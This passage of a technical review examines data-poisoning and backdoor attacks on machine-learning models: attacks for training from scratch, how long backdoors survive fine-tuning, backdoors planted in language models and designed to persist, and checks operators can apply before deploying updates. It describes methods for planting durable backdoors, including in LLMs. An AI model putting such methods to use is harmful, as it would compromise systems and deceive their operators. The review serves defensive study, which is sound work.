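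### Attacks designed for training from scratch

Feature collision failed against training from scratch partly because the attacker relied on one fixed set of features. Researchers published two attacks in 2020 that could influence models trained from new random parameters.

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) simulated the operator's training. The attacker trains 24 practice models, each at a different stage of training, and calculates how two training steps on the poisoned images would change each model's answer for the target. The attacker then adjusts the images so that these steps push the models towards the wrong answer. Between adjustments, the practice models continue training, and any that finish start again with new random parameters. The poisoned images therefore have to work from many different starting points.

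On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time against models trained from scratch, depending on the network and the classes involved. Feature collision never succeeded in the same tests. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack also succeeded more than 15% of the time against models trained by a commercial Google service, even though the attacker did not know the service's network or training settings.

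The second attack is called gradient matching. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, started from what would happen if the attacker could simply add the target to the training data with the wrong label. Training on it would push the parameters in some direction $g_t$. A clean-label attacker cannot add it, but can alter correctly labelled images so that together they push the parameters in a similar direction $g_p$. The attacker does this by minimising

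$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert},$$

which is zero when the two directions are the same. The calculation needs only one trained network, so it is much cheaper than MetaPoison. The directions match exactly only for that network's parameters, but in practice they match well enough to mislead other networks trained from scratch.

Geiping and colleagues compared the attacks on two networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, again with 1% of the images poisoned:

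| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |
| Bullseye polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |

Feature collision worked more than half the time on the smaller neural network, so its failure in the other from-scratch tests may not carry over to small models, which are common in communication networks. In the tests on the smaller network, the attacker could also make larger changes to the images, which may explain part of the difference.

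Gradient matching also succeeded 80% of the time on ImageNet against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8. Training from scratch on a very large data set therefore does not guarantee protection against a small share of poisoned images. Preparing the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

### Comparing the update methods fairly

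The most direct comparison would be to train one model from scratch and fine-tune another on the same poisoned data. Most of these experiments instead gave the attacker a new set of samples for each update method. That is reasonable if the attacker knows how the operator updates the model, but the results then compare attacks as well as update methods.

Huang and colleagues tested the same type of attack, MetaPoison, against both fine-tuning and training from scratch on CIFAR-10. It succeeded every time against fine-tuning with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. When networks were trained from scratch, 500 poisoned images gave a success rate of 40% to 90%. The attack seems to have needed far less poison against fine-tuning, but the networks and the permitted image changes differed, and the attacker knew the exact parameters that fine-tuning started from.

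Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested training from scratch and fine-tuning, using a strong attack for each. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against training from scratch on CIFAR-10. The bullseye attack succeeded 86% of the time against fine-tuning with frozen layers and 80% against fine-tuning of all layers. This suggests that unfreezing the early layers gives little protection when the attacker knows those layers' starting parameters.

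They also looked for the smallest group of poisoned images that could make an attack succeed on its own. This group contained about 8% of the poisoned images when the network was trained from scratch, and about 90% when its early layers were frozen. They explain that an attack on training from scratch has to imitate the target's effect on all the network's parameters, which small changes to an image can rarely do. When the early layers are frozen, the attack has to imitate the target's effect on only the last layer. An attacker may therefore need to add many more samples when the network is trained from scratch to get a few useful ones.

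Poisoning could also mostly fail if the attacker expects the wrong update method. For example, an operator who normally fine-tunes a public model but sometimes trains from scratch without warning might defeat samples designed for that model. Gradient matching would be less affected because it works when training starts from random parameters.

### Pretraining and wrong labels

The results so far favour training from scratch, but Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found the opposite for random labelling errors. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 11 levels of label corruption, from no random labels to all random labels, and averaged the error on clean test images.

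One group of models started with random parameters and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The other group started from a network trained on small versions of ImageNet photographs, and all its layers were fine-tuned for 10 epochs.

| Data set | Average error from scratch | Average error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.7% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.4% | 39.1% |

The benefit did not depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the related classes from ImageNet, the average error on CIFAR-10 was 14.5%.

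Pretraining helped partly because the network then needed less training. A network learns the general pattern first and memorises individual wrong labels later, so longer training on corrupted data made the models worse. A pretrained network already has useful features, so its training can stop earlier. A small set of labels known to be correct also helped more with pretraining. On CIFAR-10, a method that estimates the pattern of label errors gave an average test error of 7.2% with pretraining and 5% of the labels known to be correct, compared with 11.5% from scratch, even with 10% known to be correct.

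Random errors are easier to resist than a targeted attack because they do not all push the model in the same direction. If an image set has $K$ classes and a share $s$ of its labels is random, a sample has its correct label with probability

$$1-s+\frac{s}{K}$$

and each particular wrong label with probability $s/K$. With ten classes and 60% of the labels random, 46% of the labels are still correct, while each wrong class gets only 6%. A model that learns what similar samples have in common can still find the right answer.

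In feature collision, a targeted attacker does not need to poison most of the data set, because the poisoned sample only has to outweigh the few clean samples whose features are close to the target's. Stopping training early may not help, since most of the change in the decision boundary happened in the first epoch of the frozen-layer experiment by Shafahi and colleagues.

Longer training can still help a targeted attack when the model starts from scratch. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman found that a gradient-matching attack succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. Stopping earlier could limit the damage, but in this test it also reduced ordinary accuracy from about 95% to 92.5%.

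Pretraining therefore helps when the starting model is clean and the labelling errors are scattered, but it can also help an attacker who knows the starting model and chooses each sample carefully. In continual fine-tuning, the starting model may itself be poisoned, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not test.

A trusted starting model can also make it possible to calculate a limit on the damage from poisoning. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, a 2025 study of guarantees against poisoning, researchers trained a model on three of the four classes in a set of retinal scans, using a method that makes models resist small input changes. They then fine-tuned it on data that included the fourth class, assuming that an attacker could poison up to 10% of each training batch. They calculated a minimum accuracy that held for any attack within set limits. This minimum fell as they allowed larger changes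 to the data, and it fell faster when the attacker could also change labels.

### Poison counts and poison shares

Most of the experiments above describe the attacker's strength as a poison share. For backdoors in language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents across this range, so more clean data did not make the attack weaker. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

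The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a share about 43 times smaller. A safety limit set as a percentage could therefore be strict enough for a small data set but far too loose for a large one. If 100 poisoned samples are enough to plant a backdoor, they make up 1% of a set of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a set of a million.

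The result may not apply directly to an operator who collects more data for the same model. In the main experiments, the models grew along with their data sets, and a larger model may learn more from each poisoned document. Network models are also far smaller than language models.

The image benchmark shows that the number of poisoned images alone can also be misleading. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. The set-ups differed between attacks, but each attack's set-up stayed the same as the training set grew.

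| Attack | What they trained | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | All layers, by fine-tuning | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | All layers, from scratch | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Within each row, the share of poisoned images stays the same while their number rises. The convex polytope attack became much less successful as the number rose. A constant share would have kept success level, and more poisoned images should not have reduced it, so neither the share nor the number alone determines success.

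One possible explanation is that the attacks differ in how much clean data counteracts them. A larger data set may contain more clean samples close to a convex polytope target, from which the model learns the right answer. An unusual backdoor trigger may never appear in clean data, however much the operator collects. More data would then protect the model's answers on ordinary inputs better than those on inputs with the trigger. An operator estimating risk should therefore consider how many samples an attacker can supply and how often similar clean samples occur, as well as the share of the data that is poisoned.

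### How far the results apply to network traffic

All the comparisons of update methods above use images or text, but some experiments on network data support parts of their findings. Severi and colleagues' backdoors could succeed in boosted trees when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. These trees inherit no old parameters, so training from scratch does not prevent backdoors in models trained on network data either.

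Simple label flipping can require poisoning a much larger share of the data. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), researchers trained a small quantum classifier on 1,600 samples and relabelled some of the attacks as normal traffic. Flipping 5% or 10% of the 1,134 attack labels had no measurable effect on attack detection, but at 15%, or 170 labels, the model missed 38.7% of attacks. A test that flips 10% of the labels could therefore make a model look safe when flipping slightly more would cause it to miss many attacks. The researchers did not compare fine-tuning with training from scratch, and the model's clean accuracy varied a lot between random starting points, so the exact threshold may not apply to other detectors.

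Some network systems have frozen layers, such as the fixed encoders in Fu and colleagues' IDSMorph. An attacker with a copy of the encoders could look for harmless connections whose features match those of a planned attack. A single connection would probably have little effect, because the system sets its boundary from groups of connections rather than fitting a label to each sample.

Network data may also be harder to alter as precisely as these attacks require. An image attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly, whereas a traffic record may have only a few dozen values, many of which depend on each other. For example, adding bytes to a connection can also change its duration and number of packets. Severi and colleagues worked within such limits by adding whole connections to the traffic. A fair test of feature collision or gradient matching on a network model would need to respect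 the same limits, because a poisoned record that no real device could produce might never get into the training data.

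## How long planted behaviour survives later updates

An attacker who poisons one update can influence later versions of the model through poisoned samples that stay in the training window or through parameters that the next model inherits. Fine-tuning starts from the previous model's parameters, so it can preserve planted behaviour even after the operator has deleted every poisoned sample. The behaviour then lasts until clean updates happen to erase it.

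### What clean updates erase

A linear model trained with squared error shows which planted changes fade. Suppose that the model predicts $w^\top x$ for input $x$, and that its error on clean data is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(w^\top x-y)^2\right].$$

Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise this error, and let $e=w-w^*$ be the amount by which poisoning has moved the model away from them. One step of gradient descent on clean data, with learning rate $\eta$, changes $e$ to

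$$(I-\eta C)\,e, \qquad C=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

The matrix $C$ records how much clean inputs vary in each direction, where a direction is a weighted combination of features. Along a direction in which $C$ has curvature $c$ (an eigenvalue of $C$), each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta c$. If every update consists of $s$ steps, the error along that direction after $k$ clean updates is

$$e_k=(1-\eta c)^{sk}\,e_0.$$

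With a small enough learning rate, the error shrinks towards zero wherever $c$ is positive. Where $c$ is zero, clean data provide no information about that combination of weights, and the error stays the same however long training continues.

For example, suppose an intrusion detector uses two features. One is an ordinary measurement with an average square of 1. The other equals 1 if a connection contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and is unrelated to the measurement. Poisoning has changed both weights, and the operator then fine-tunes on clean data with a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 steps per update. The table shows how much of the error in each weight remains.

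| Weight affected | Curvature | After 1 update | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary measurement | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | Almost none |
| Trigger, found in 1% of clean connections | 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| Trigger, never found in clean connections | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A backdoor can therefore last much longer than general damage to accuracy. Retraining on ordinary traffic quickly corrects errors on ordinary inputs, but it cannot correct the model's response to a pattern that never appears in that traffic.

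In the linear model, drift in the correct labels does not make the planted behaviour fade faster. If a poisoned model and an unpoisoned one receive the same clean updates, the labels affect both equally, so the difference between the models shrinks at the same rate whatever the labels are. Drift in the inputs can speed up the fading, but only if the new traffic varies in the direction of the trigger.

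A backdoor's survival is harder to predict in neural networks, because a trigger rarely has a weight of its own and usually works through neurons that also process clean inputs. Updates on clean data can change those neurons, so the backdoor may fade even if the trigger never appears again.

### Forgetting in image models

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, measured how quickly this happens in image classifiers, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained an initial network on half of the training set and used the other half to create artificial drift, rotating the digits by a further 4 degrees at each update or shifting the photographs' hue by a further 0.02. Without updates to the network, 15 rounds of drift reduced accuracy from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to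 74% on the photographs.

The attacker poisoned either the initial training set or the first update, and then stopped. By default, 10% of the images in the poisoned set had a trigger and the attacker's label. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger: a small patch, a pattern blended into the image, and a slight, hard-to-see warping of the image. They fine-tuned each model through 15 updates.

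Their measure, survivability, is the number of updates after poisoning stops during which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, which they set at 50%. They counted up to 14 updates. All three backdoors faded as the models learned from clean data, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. The table shows what affected survivability.

| Change in the experiment | Effect on survivability |
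|---|---|
| Poisoning the initial training set instead of the first update | Usually longer |
| Larger poison share | Longer at first, then shorter, and finally zero |
| More visible trigger | Longer |
| More drift between updates | Shorter |
| Higher learning rate | Shorter, reaching zero at a rate of 0.5 |
| 20 passes through each update's data instead of 5 | Slightly shorter in most cases |
| Poisoning two or five updates instead of one | Usually longer |

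If the attacker kept poisoning a large enough share of every update, the backdoor did not fade at all.

According to Li and colleagues, backdoors from the initial training set probably lasted longer because training from scratch spread them more widely through the network. The operator may have more time to inspect an initial model before deployment than to inspect a routine update.

A constant learning rate of 0.5 removed the backdoors but also reduced the model's accuracy, which was 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs after 15 updates. Li and colleagues got better results by raising the learning rate from zero to 0.5 and then lowering it again during each update. Survivability fell to zero in most cases, including when the attacker had poisoned several updates, while accuracy stayed at 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs.

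A survivability of zero means only that the attack success rate was no longer above 50% after the first clean update, so the backdoor may still be present. If an attack on an intrusion detector still works 40% of the time, an attacker who can make five independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, so the detector could still be unsafe.

The linear model also suggests that these backdoors faded because they shared neurons with clean inputs. The experiments used weight decay, a common setting that slightly shrinks every weight at each step, including weights that clean data never use. But with the settings Li and colleagues report, weight decay alone would need about 14,000 steps to halve such a weight. The 15 updates would have taken only about 4,000 steps if each used all the reserved images in batches of 512.

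### The theorem and its assumption

Li and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning can bring a poisoned model arbitrarily close to the clean one. Let $\alpha$ be the poison share and $\epsilon$ the distance from the clean model that the operator will tolerate. The theorem gives the number of fine-tuning steps as

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\left(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b\right)}.$$

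Here $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are the lowest curvatures of the error on clean and poisoned data, and $\gamma_p$ is the limit on how quickly the gradient of the poisoned-data error can change. The learning rate has to fall in proportion to the number of steps already taken.

The theorem assumes that both errors are strongly convex, meaning their curvature is above some positive minimum in every direction. It therefore does not apply to the case that most favours an attacker, in the last row of the earlier table, where clean data give no curvature in the direction of the trigger. The theorem also assumes that the fine-tuning data come from the same distribution as the original clean data, so it does not cover drift.

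The theorem assumes strongly convex errors, which neural networks generally do not have. According to the formula, a larger poison share always takes more steps to undo, but in the experiments very large shares made backdoors fade faster. Li and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

### Static and changing models

These results seem to contradict earlier studies, which found fine-tuning an unreliable defence against backdoors. Li and colleagues point out that those studies fine-tuned static models, which did not have to adapt to new data.

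A trained model already fits clean data from its original distribution, so further training on similar data produces small errors and therefore small parameter changes. The neurons that support the backdoor may hardly change. When the data drifts, the model makes larger errors, and the larger parameter changes needed to correct them can disturb the backdoor too. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that backdoors faded faster when the images changed more between updates.

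Slow drift could therefore help an attacker. Puffer's video traffic seems to have changed so little that daily retraining barely improved the Fugu model, and retraining might also do little to change a backdoor in a similar system. A major reconfiguration, such as the new cell on Yu and colleagues' O-RAN testbed, would be more likely to disrupt a backdoor. Nobody tested backdoors on either system, and the artificial drift in Li and colleagues' images may not resemble drift in network traffic.

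### Backdoors designed to last

The attackers in Li and colleagues' experiments did not try to protect their backdoors from later updates. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) designed attacks to survive such updates. The models they studied learn a series of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of object classes and then another, and were trained with methods that reduce catastrophic forgetting.

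Some of these methods penalise changes to parameters that were important for earlier tasks. Others replay old samples, or artificial copies of them, alongside new data. Both can slow the removal of poison. As in Hu and Duan's analysis, a penalty for moving away from the old weights keeps part of any old error. If the penalty has strength $h$ and each update of the linear model runs until the weights settle, the share that remains is

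$$\frac{h}{c+h}.$$

For example, 90% of the error remains after each update when $c=1$ and $h=9$. The penalty protects useful knowledge and planted behaviour in the same way.

Ordinary backdoors still faded under these methods. Guo and colleagues followed one example image through five tasks. For that image, a clean-label attack stopped working at the second task, a patch trigger at the third and a variable trigger at the fourth.

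The latent task backdoor lasted longer because the attacker put it in neurons that later training was unlikely to change. The attacker controls the training of one task and finds the neurons that matter most for it by measuring how sensitive the model's error is to each neuron. The attacker then trains on images with the trigger while adding a small value to the weights of most of those neurons. Later tasks use clean data and unmodified code. In a separate test of neuron stability, important neurons changed by 0.05 on average over later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones.

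In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues added a small patch to 5% of the first task's images. They tested this attack on three image data sets, two types of neural network and six continual-learning methods. Its average success rate was between 82% and 95% in all 36 combinations, and at least 90% in 26 of them. When they put the backdoor in random neurons instead, it began to fail at the second task.

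They also describe a blind task backdoor, in which altered code changes how the model calculates its error during training. It had similar success rates, but the altered code keeps adding triggers and protecting the backdoor in every task, so only the latent version shows how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops.

The latent attack changes the training process and the weights, so someone who can falsify only a phone's readings could not carry it out. A model supplier could, and so could someone who took over the training host during one update. The attack may also work less well on a model that keeps learning the same job, such as traffic steering. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, different tasks used mostly different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4%. Updates for the same job would probably reuse many of the same neurons, so clean updates might disturb the backdoor more.

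### Triggers that clean training reinforces

An attacker can also choose a trigger that lets later training on clean data strengthen the backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this on three small language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They searched for trigger words that made the backdoor task's gradient point in a similar direction to the clean task's, so a training step that improves the clean task tends to strengthen the backdoor too. Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack uses the relation between gradients in the opposite way, so that one training step on a poisoned batch damages clean performance.

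The attacker planted the backdoor during training on sentiment classification, which means labelling text as positive or negative. The model refused to answer when the trigger was present. A user unaware of the attack then fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment data, followed by programming and mathematics.

On the LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, the success rate of a simple trigger fell from 87% to 4% after training on the clean sentiment data, and to 2% after training on the other tasks. The specially chosen trigger worked 100% of the time at every stage. Across all three models, it worked 99% to 100% of the time at the end.

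These final figures come from fine-tuning that mixed some clean sentiment data into the programming and mathematics tasks. On the largest model, Cui and colleagues compared this replay with two other ways of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning on the new tasks | Attack success rate | Sentiment accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, no replay | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All parameters, with clean sentiment data replayed | 100% | 88% | 46% |
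| Some parameters frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Replaying clean data helped preserve both the model's performance on the sentiment task and the backdoor already in the model. In Hu and Duan's experiments, stored clean images instead reduced the damage from new poisoned batches. Old clean data can therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether the model has already been poisoned.

The attack had side effects. After the same later training, the largest backdoored model scored 41% on mathematics and a model without a backdoor scored 59%, although Cui and colleagues say that the attack preserved accuracy on clean tasks.

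### Backdoors inherited from pretrained models

Transfer learning can preserve a backdoor without any of these precautions if the operator freezes the layers that contain it. Training does not change frozen layers, so clean data cannot remove a backdoor from them.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, planted a backdoor for a class that did not yet exist in the model. For example, an attacker might publish a model that recognises celebrities and contains a backdoor for a company employee. The backdoor becomes active when the company adapts the model to recognise its staff.

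The attacker first retrains the original model with some images of the target class. They then design a trigger that makes any image produce nearly the same internal features as the target class, and adjust the model's weights to strengthen this effect. Finally, they restore the original output layer, which has no label for the target, and publish the model with advice on which layers to freeze.

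When a user follows this advice and adds the target class, the new output layer learns to connect the target's features with its label. An image with the trigger produces almost the same features, so it gets the same label, even if the user's own training data is clean.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four image tasks, with the attacker using at most 50 images of the target. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises. With one image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces. The adapted models were about as accurate as those built from clean pretrained models, except on faces, where accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%.

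They also evaluated four defences, and only training several layers during transfer disrupted the backdoor. This may reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

The same attack on a network would probably come through a supplier. An operator might build an intrusion detector on a supplier's traffic encoder and later add a class for a new kind of application. If the encoder contained a latent backdoor for that class, malicious traffic with the trigger could pass as the new application. Fine-tuning on clean data over many updates could weaken the backdoor, but starting each update from the same frozen encoder would restore it at full strength every time.

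Backdoors can also survive later training that changes the whole model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes language models that had 0.1% of their pretraining data poisoned and then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The attack success rate was low straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format in which the attack worked. With one type of poison and an ordinary piece of text as the trigger, the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of the time after the three later stages, respectively. A low success rate in a pretrained model may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the finished model.

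With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were only 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Under the linear model, we would expect a rare trigger to last longer, because clean data seldom contain it. But neither trigger's rate changed much between the first stage and the last, so the difference probably comes more from how well the models learned each trigger, or how the first stage activated it, than from how fast they forgot it.

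These figures count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts on a prompt works. A rate of 92% could correspond to an average success rate of about 8% per attempt. That low rate would matter less to an attacker who can try many times than to one with a single chance.

### Lasting damage from one poisoned update

Poisoning one update can also damage accuracy on data that the attacker never touched. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues studied this in image classifiers that learn new classes over time without storing old images (*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, 2025). The attacker could access the images for only one task and could not see the model.

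Pawlak and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third with their "bait" attack. The attacker blurs all the training images of half the classes in a task and leaves the labels alone. The model learns to tell the classes apart by blur, which fails on sharp images. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, without and then with the attack.

| Training method | Earlier classes | Poisoned task | Later classes |
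|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 93.4% → 93.8% | 93.6% → 46.2% | 92.4% → 92.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 62.3% → 43.8% | 50.2% → 41.9% | 63.9% → 50.2% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 11.6% → 3.7% | 20.0% → 16.7% | 24.0% → 24.9% |

Learning without Forgetting trains the new model partly to reproduce the old model's predictions. Elastic Weight Consolidation penalises changes to important parameters. When the model learned all the classes together, the attack reduced accuracy only on the poisoned task. Under Learning without Forgetting, it also reduced accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on earlier classes and 13.7 points on later ones. Elastic Weight Consolidation performed so badly even without an attack that its results provide little evidence about poisoning.

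In a test on CIFAR-100, a tenfold increase in the strength of Learning without Forgetting raised the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points but reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4.

Storing 2,000 clean images from earlier tasks almost entirely prevented damage to the other classes. Pawlak and colleagues note that this advantage is unrealistic, because their set-up guarantees the stored images are clean.

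The attack also requires control over most of the data in the poisoned task. It was much less effective when the attacker blurred 80% of the images in the chosen classes than when the attacker blurred all of them. A few phones could not control that large a share of the data for a large steering model, but a rogue cell might if the operator updated the model on data from one cell at a time. Mixing data from many cells in each update would make the attack harder.

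### What retraining from scratch leaves in place

Retraining from scratch keeps none of the old model's parameters, so it removes even backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning, unless poisoned data or labels reintroduce them.

Poisoned data can maintain a backdoor for as long as they stay in the training window. If a model is retrained from scratch daily on a 14-day window, a backdoor that needs few poisoned samples could survive for 13 updates after the first poisoned model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on new data alone, the backdoor's success rate in some image tests fell below 50% after one clean update. Retraining from scratch can therefore preserve a backdoor for longer than fine-tuning if it keeps using the poisoned data for longer.

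Planted behaviour can also pass to a new model through labels. Suppose an intrusion detector has a backdoor that makes it classify malicious connections as benign when they contain a trigger. The operator stores new connections with the detector's own labels, deletes all the old data and trains a new decision tree from scratch. If the attacker kept sending connections with the trigger, the new data include them labelled "benign", and the new tree learns the same mistake.

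Correct labels from another source can stop this, but they may have to outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose the new tree puts all connections with the trigger in one group and gives the group its most common label. If the old detector labels 60% of them "benign" and analysts correctly label the other 40%, the new tree wrongly classifies them all as benign, and the same thing happens at the next update. If the analysts label 60%, the backdoor disappears after one update. A model that estimates probabilities might change more gradually, but it would still depend on where its labels come from.

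If new data does not contain the trigger, its absence can help a backdoor survive fine-tuning, because clean data may not correct it. A model trained from scratch that inherits only the old model's labels usually does not acquire the backdoor in this case, because it has no wrongly labelled examples to learn from. To preserve the backdoor, the attacker has to keep sending traffic that contains the trigger, which may reveal it.

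Learning without Forgetting keeps the old model's parameters and also uses its predictions as training targets, so Guo and colleagues' results with that method cannot show which of the two carries planted behaviour into the new model. An experiment could separate them by training each new model from fresh parameters, varying only the share of its labels that come from its predecessor, and measuring the attack success rate after every update.

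## Checking data and models before each update is deployed

An operator can check an update when new data arrive, before training, before the new model goes into service and while it runs. Each check catches only some kinds of poisoning.

The table lists six checks in the order they would be applied to an update. The entries for source limits, model comparison and staged release follow from how those checks work, not from experiments.

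| Check | What it can catch | Under drift | Under gradual poisoning | Against a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording origin and time | Data from unknown sources, or altered after collection | Still works | Records false data from a real device as valid | Same weakness |
| Limit on each source | A few sources supplying much of the data | Holds back data from a busy new source | Slows the attack | Fails if a few samples are enough |
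| Outlier filter | Samples unlike the rest, or labelled unlike their neighbours | Discards new kinds of normal traffic | Each sample looks nearly normal | Misses poisoned samples that resemble normal traffic |
| Testing samples on trusted data | Samples that reduce accuracy | Rejects correct samples if the trusted data are old | Each sample has too little effect | Accuracy does not fall |
| Comparing the new model with the deployed one | Sudden changes in output | Flags changes the network needs | Each change is small | Outputs differ only when the trigger is present |
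| Staged release and monitoring | Errors on live traffic | Keeps an outdated model in service longer | A slow decline looks like ageing | The attacker can wait for full release |

### Origin, time and source limits

To limit each source's contribution, group data by date or find an attacker's samples later, an operator needs a record of where and when the network collected each sample. This record does not show whether a sample is true. If a phone with a valid subscription sends a false reading, the record still correctly names that phone as the source.

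NIST notes that operators can protect a cleaned data set with provenance and integrity records, which would reveal any change between cleaning and training. In O-RAN, the network would need to record the origin and time of each measurement before the data reach storage that xApps can write to. Otherwise, a malicious xApp could alter a measurement before it is protected.

Limiting how much data each source can contribute forces an attacker to take longer or use more machines. In Severi and colleagues' set-up, one infected machine could produce 1,000 data points in less than nine hours. If the operator accepted at most 100 points per machine per day, the attacker would need ten days or ten machines to supply the same number. But Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker can pose as many different users. A limit per phone also does little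 against a rogue cell, which reports on every phone it serves, so the operator would need a limit per cell too.

### Filtering unusual samples

Outlier filters rely on poisoned samples being different from clean ones. Curie, the filter that Laishram and Phoha placed between the data buffer and retraining, looks for samples whose labels differ from those of samples with similar features. It groups samples by their features, then adds the label as an extra coordinate with a large weight and measures each sample's average distance from ten random members of its group. A flipped label puts a sample far from its neighbours, so the filter removes it.

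On images of handwritten digits with 5% poison, the filter raised accuracy from 85.1% to 99.0% and reduced the false-positive rate from 22.1% to 1.9%. Without poison, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Laishram and Phoha measured accuracy by cross-validation, apparently on the same data that they had poisoned or filtered, so some of the improvement may come from removing poisoned samples from the test data.

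Laishram and Phoha's filter, Curie, would probably miss clean-label attacks such as feature collision. They leave open whether an attacker could design samples that pass the filter and still poison the classifier. On network data, a standard anomaly detector missed almost all of Severi and colleagues' backdoor samples.

The training data for intrusion detectors often has no labels to compare. NIST describes an early method for such data, which researchers applied to network packets. The method trains several models on different subsets of the data and removes samples by majority vote. This should work when the attack appears in only a few subsets. If the attacker is active throughout the collection period, most of the models learn to treat the attack as normal.

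In O-RAN, filtering has so far focused on live data. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) describes a telemetry detector built as an xApp. The detector collects reports from the base stations, checks them and stores them in a database that other xApps read. Unlike an earlier version, which only tagged suspicious reports, it can drop them. The whole framework, which also inspects messages and checks xApps for tampering, added less than 80 milliseconds of delay with 500 phones.

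This check could also protect training data if the operator trains only on the checked database. However, applications that need data very quickly can read the raw reports, and a training pipeline that did the same would also bypass the check. Under the example policy, the system drops reports with small deviations but alerts administrators only to moderate and large ones. A patient attacker who keeps deviations small might therefore lose some samples without anyone investigating.

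### Testing samples on trusted data

An operator with a small set of reliable samples can test how each new sample affects the model. RONI, a method that NIST describes, compares the model's accuracy with and without the new sample and excludes the sample if it lowers accuracy. Unlike an outlier filter, RONI can accept an unusual sample that does not lower accuracy.

The test cannot detect effects that the trusted set does not measure. With 2,000 trusted connections, one changed decision alters accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, and a sample that changes no decision has no visible effect. Together, a thousand such samples could still plant a backdoor. Testing the samples as a group would reveal more, but only if the trusted set contained the trigger.

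The trusted set also has to be updated as the network changes. After the operator adds a new cell, the labels on old measurements may no longer be correct. Correct new samples then appear to reduce accuracy, and the operator could reject data that the model needs. Updating the trusted set solves this, but it gives an attacker another dataset to influence unless someone checks it independently.

### Comparing models and releasing in stages

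Before release, the operator can run the new model and the deployed one on the same recent inputs and count how often their outputs differ. Comparing them separately in each cell would make errors from a targeted attack much easier to see, because a network-wide average can hide them. If a traffic-steering model becomes 30 percentage points less accurate in one of 100 equally busy cells, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points.

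A large disagreement between the two models does not show which one is wrong. The new model may differ because a clean update corrected earlier poisoning, which Hu and Duan's task-to-task check also has to allow for. Comparing the new model with a much older one would help to reveal gradual poisoning, but ordinary drift also adds to the total change.

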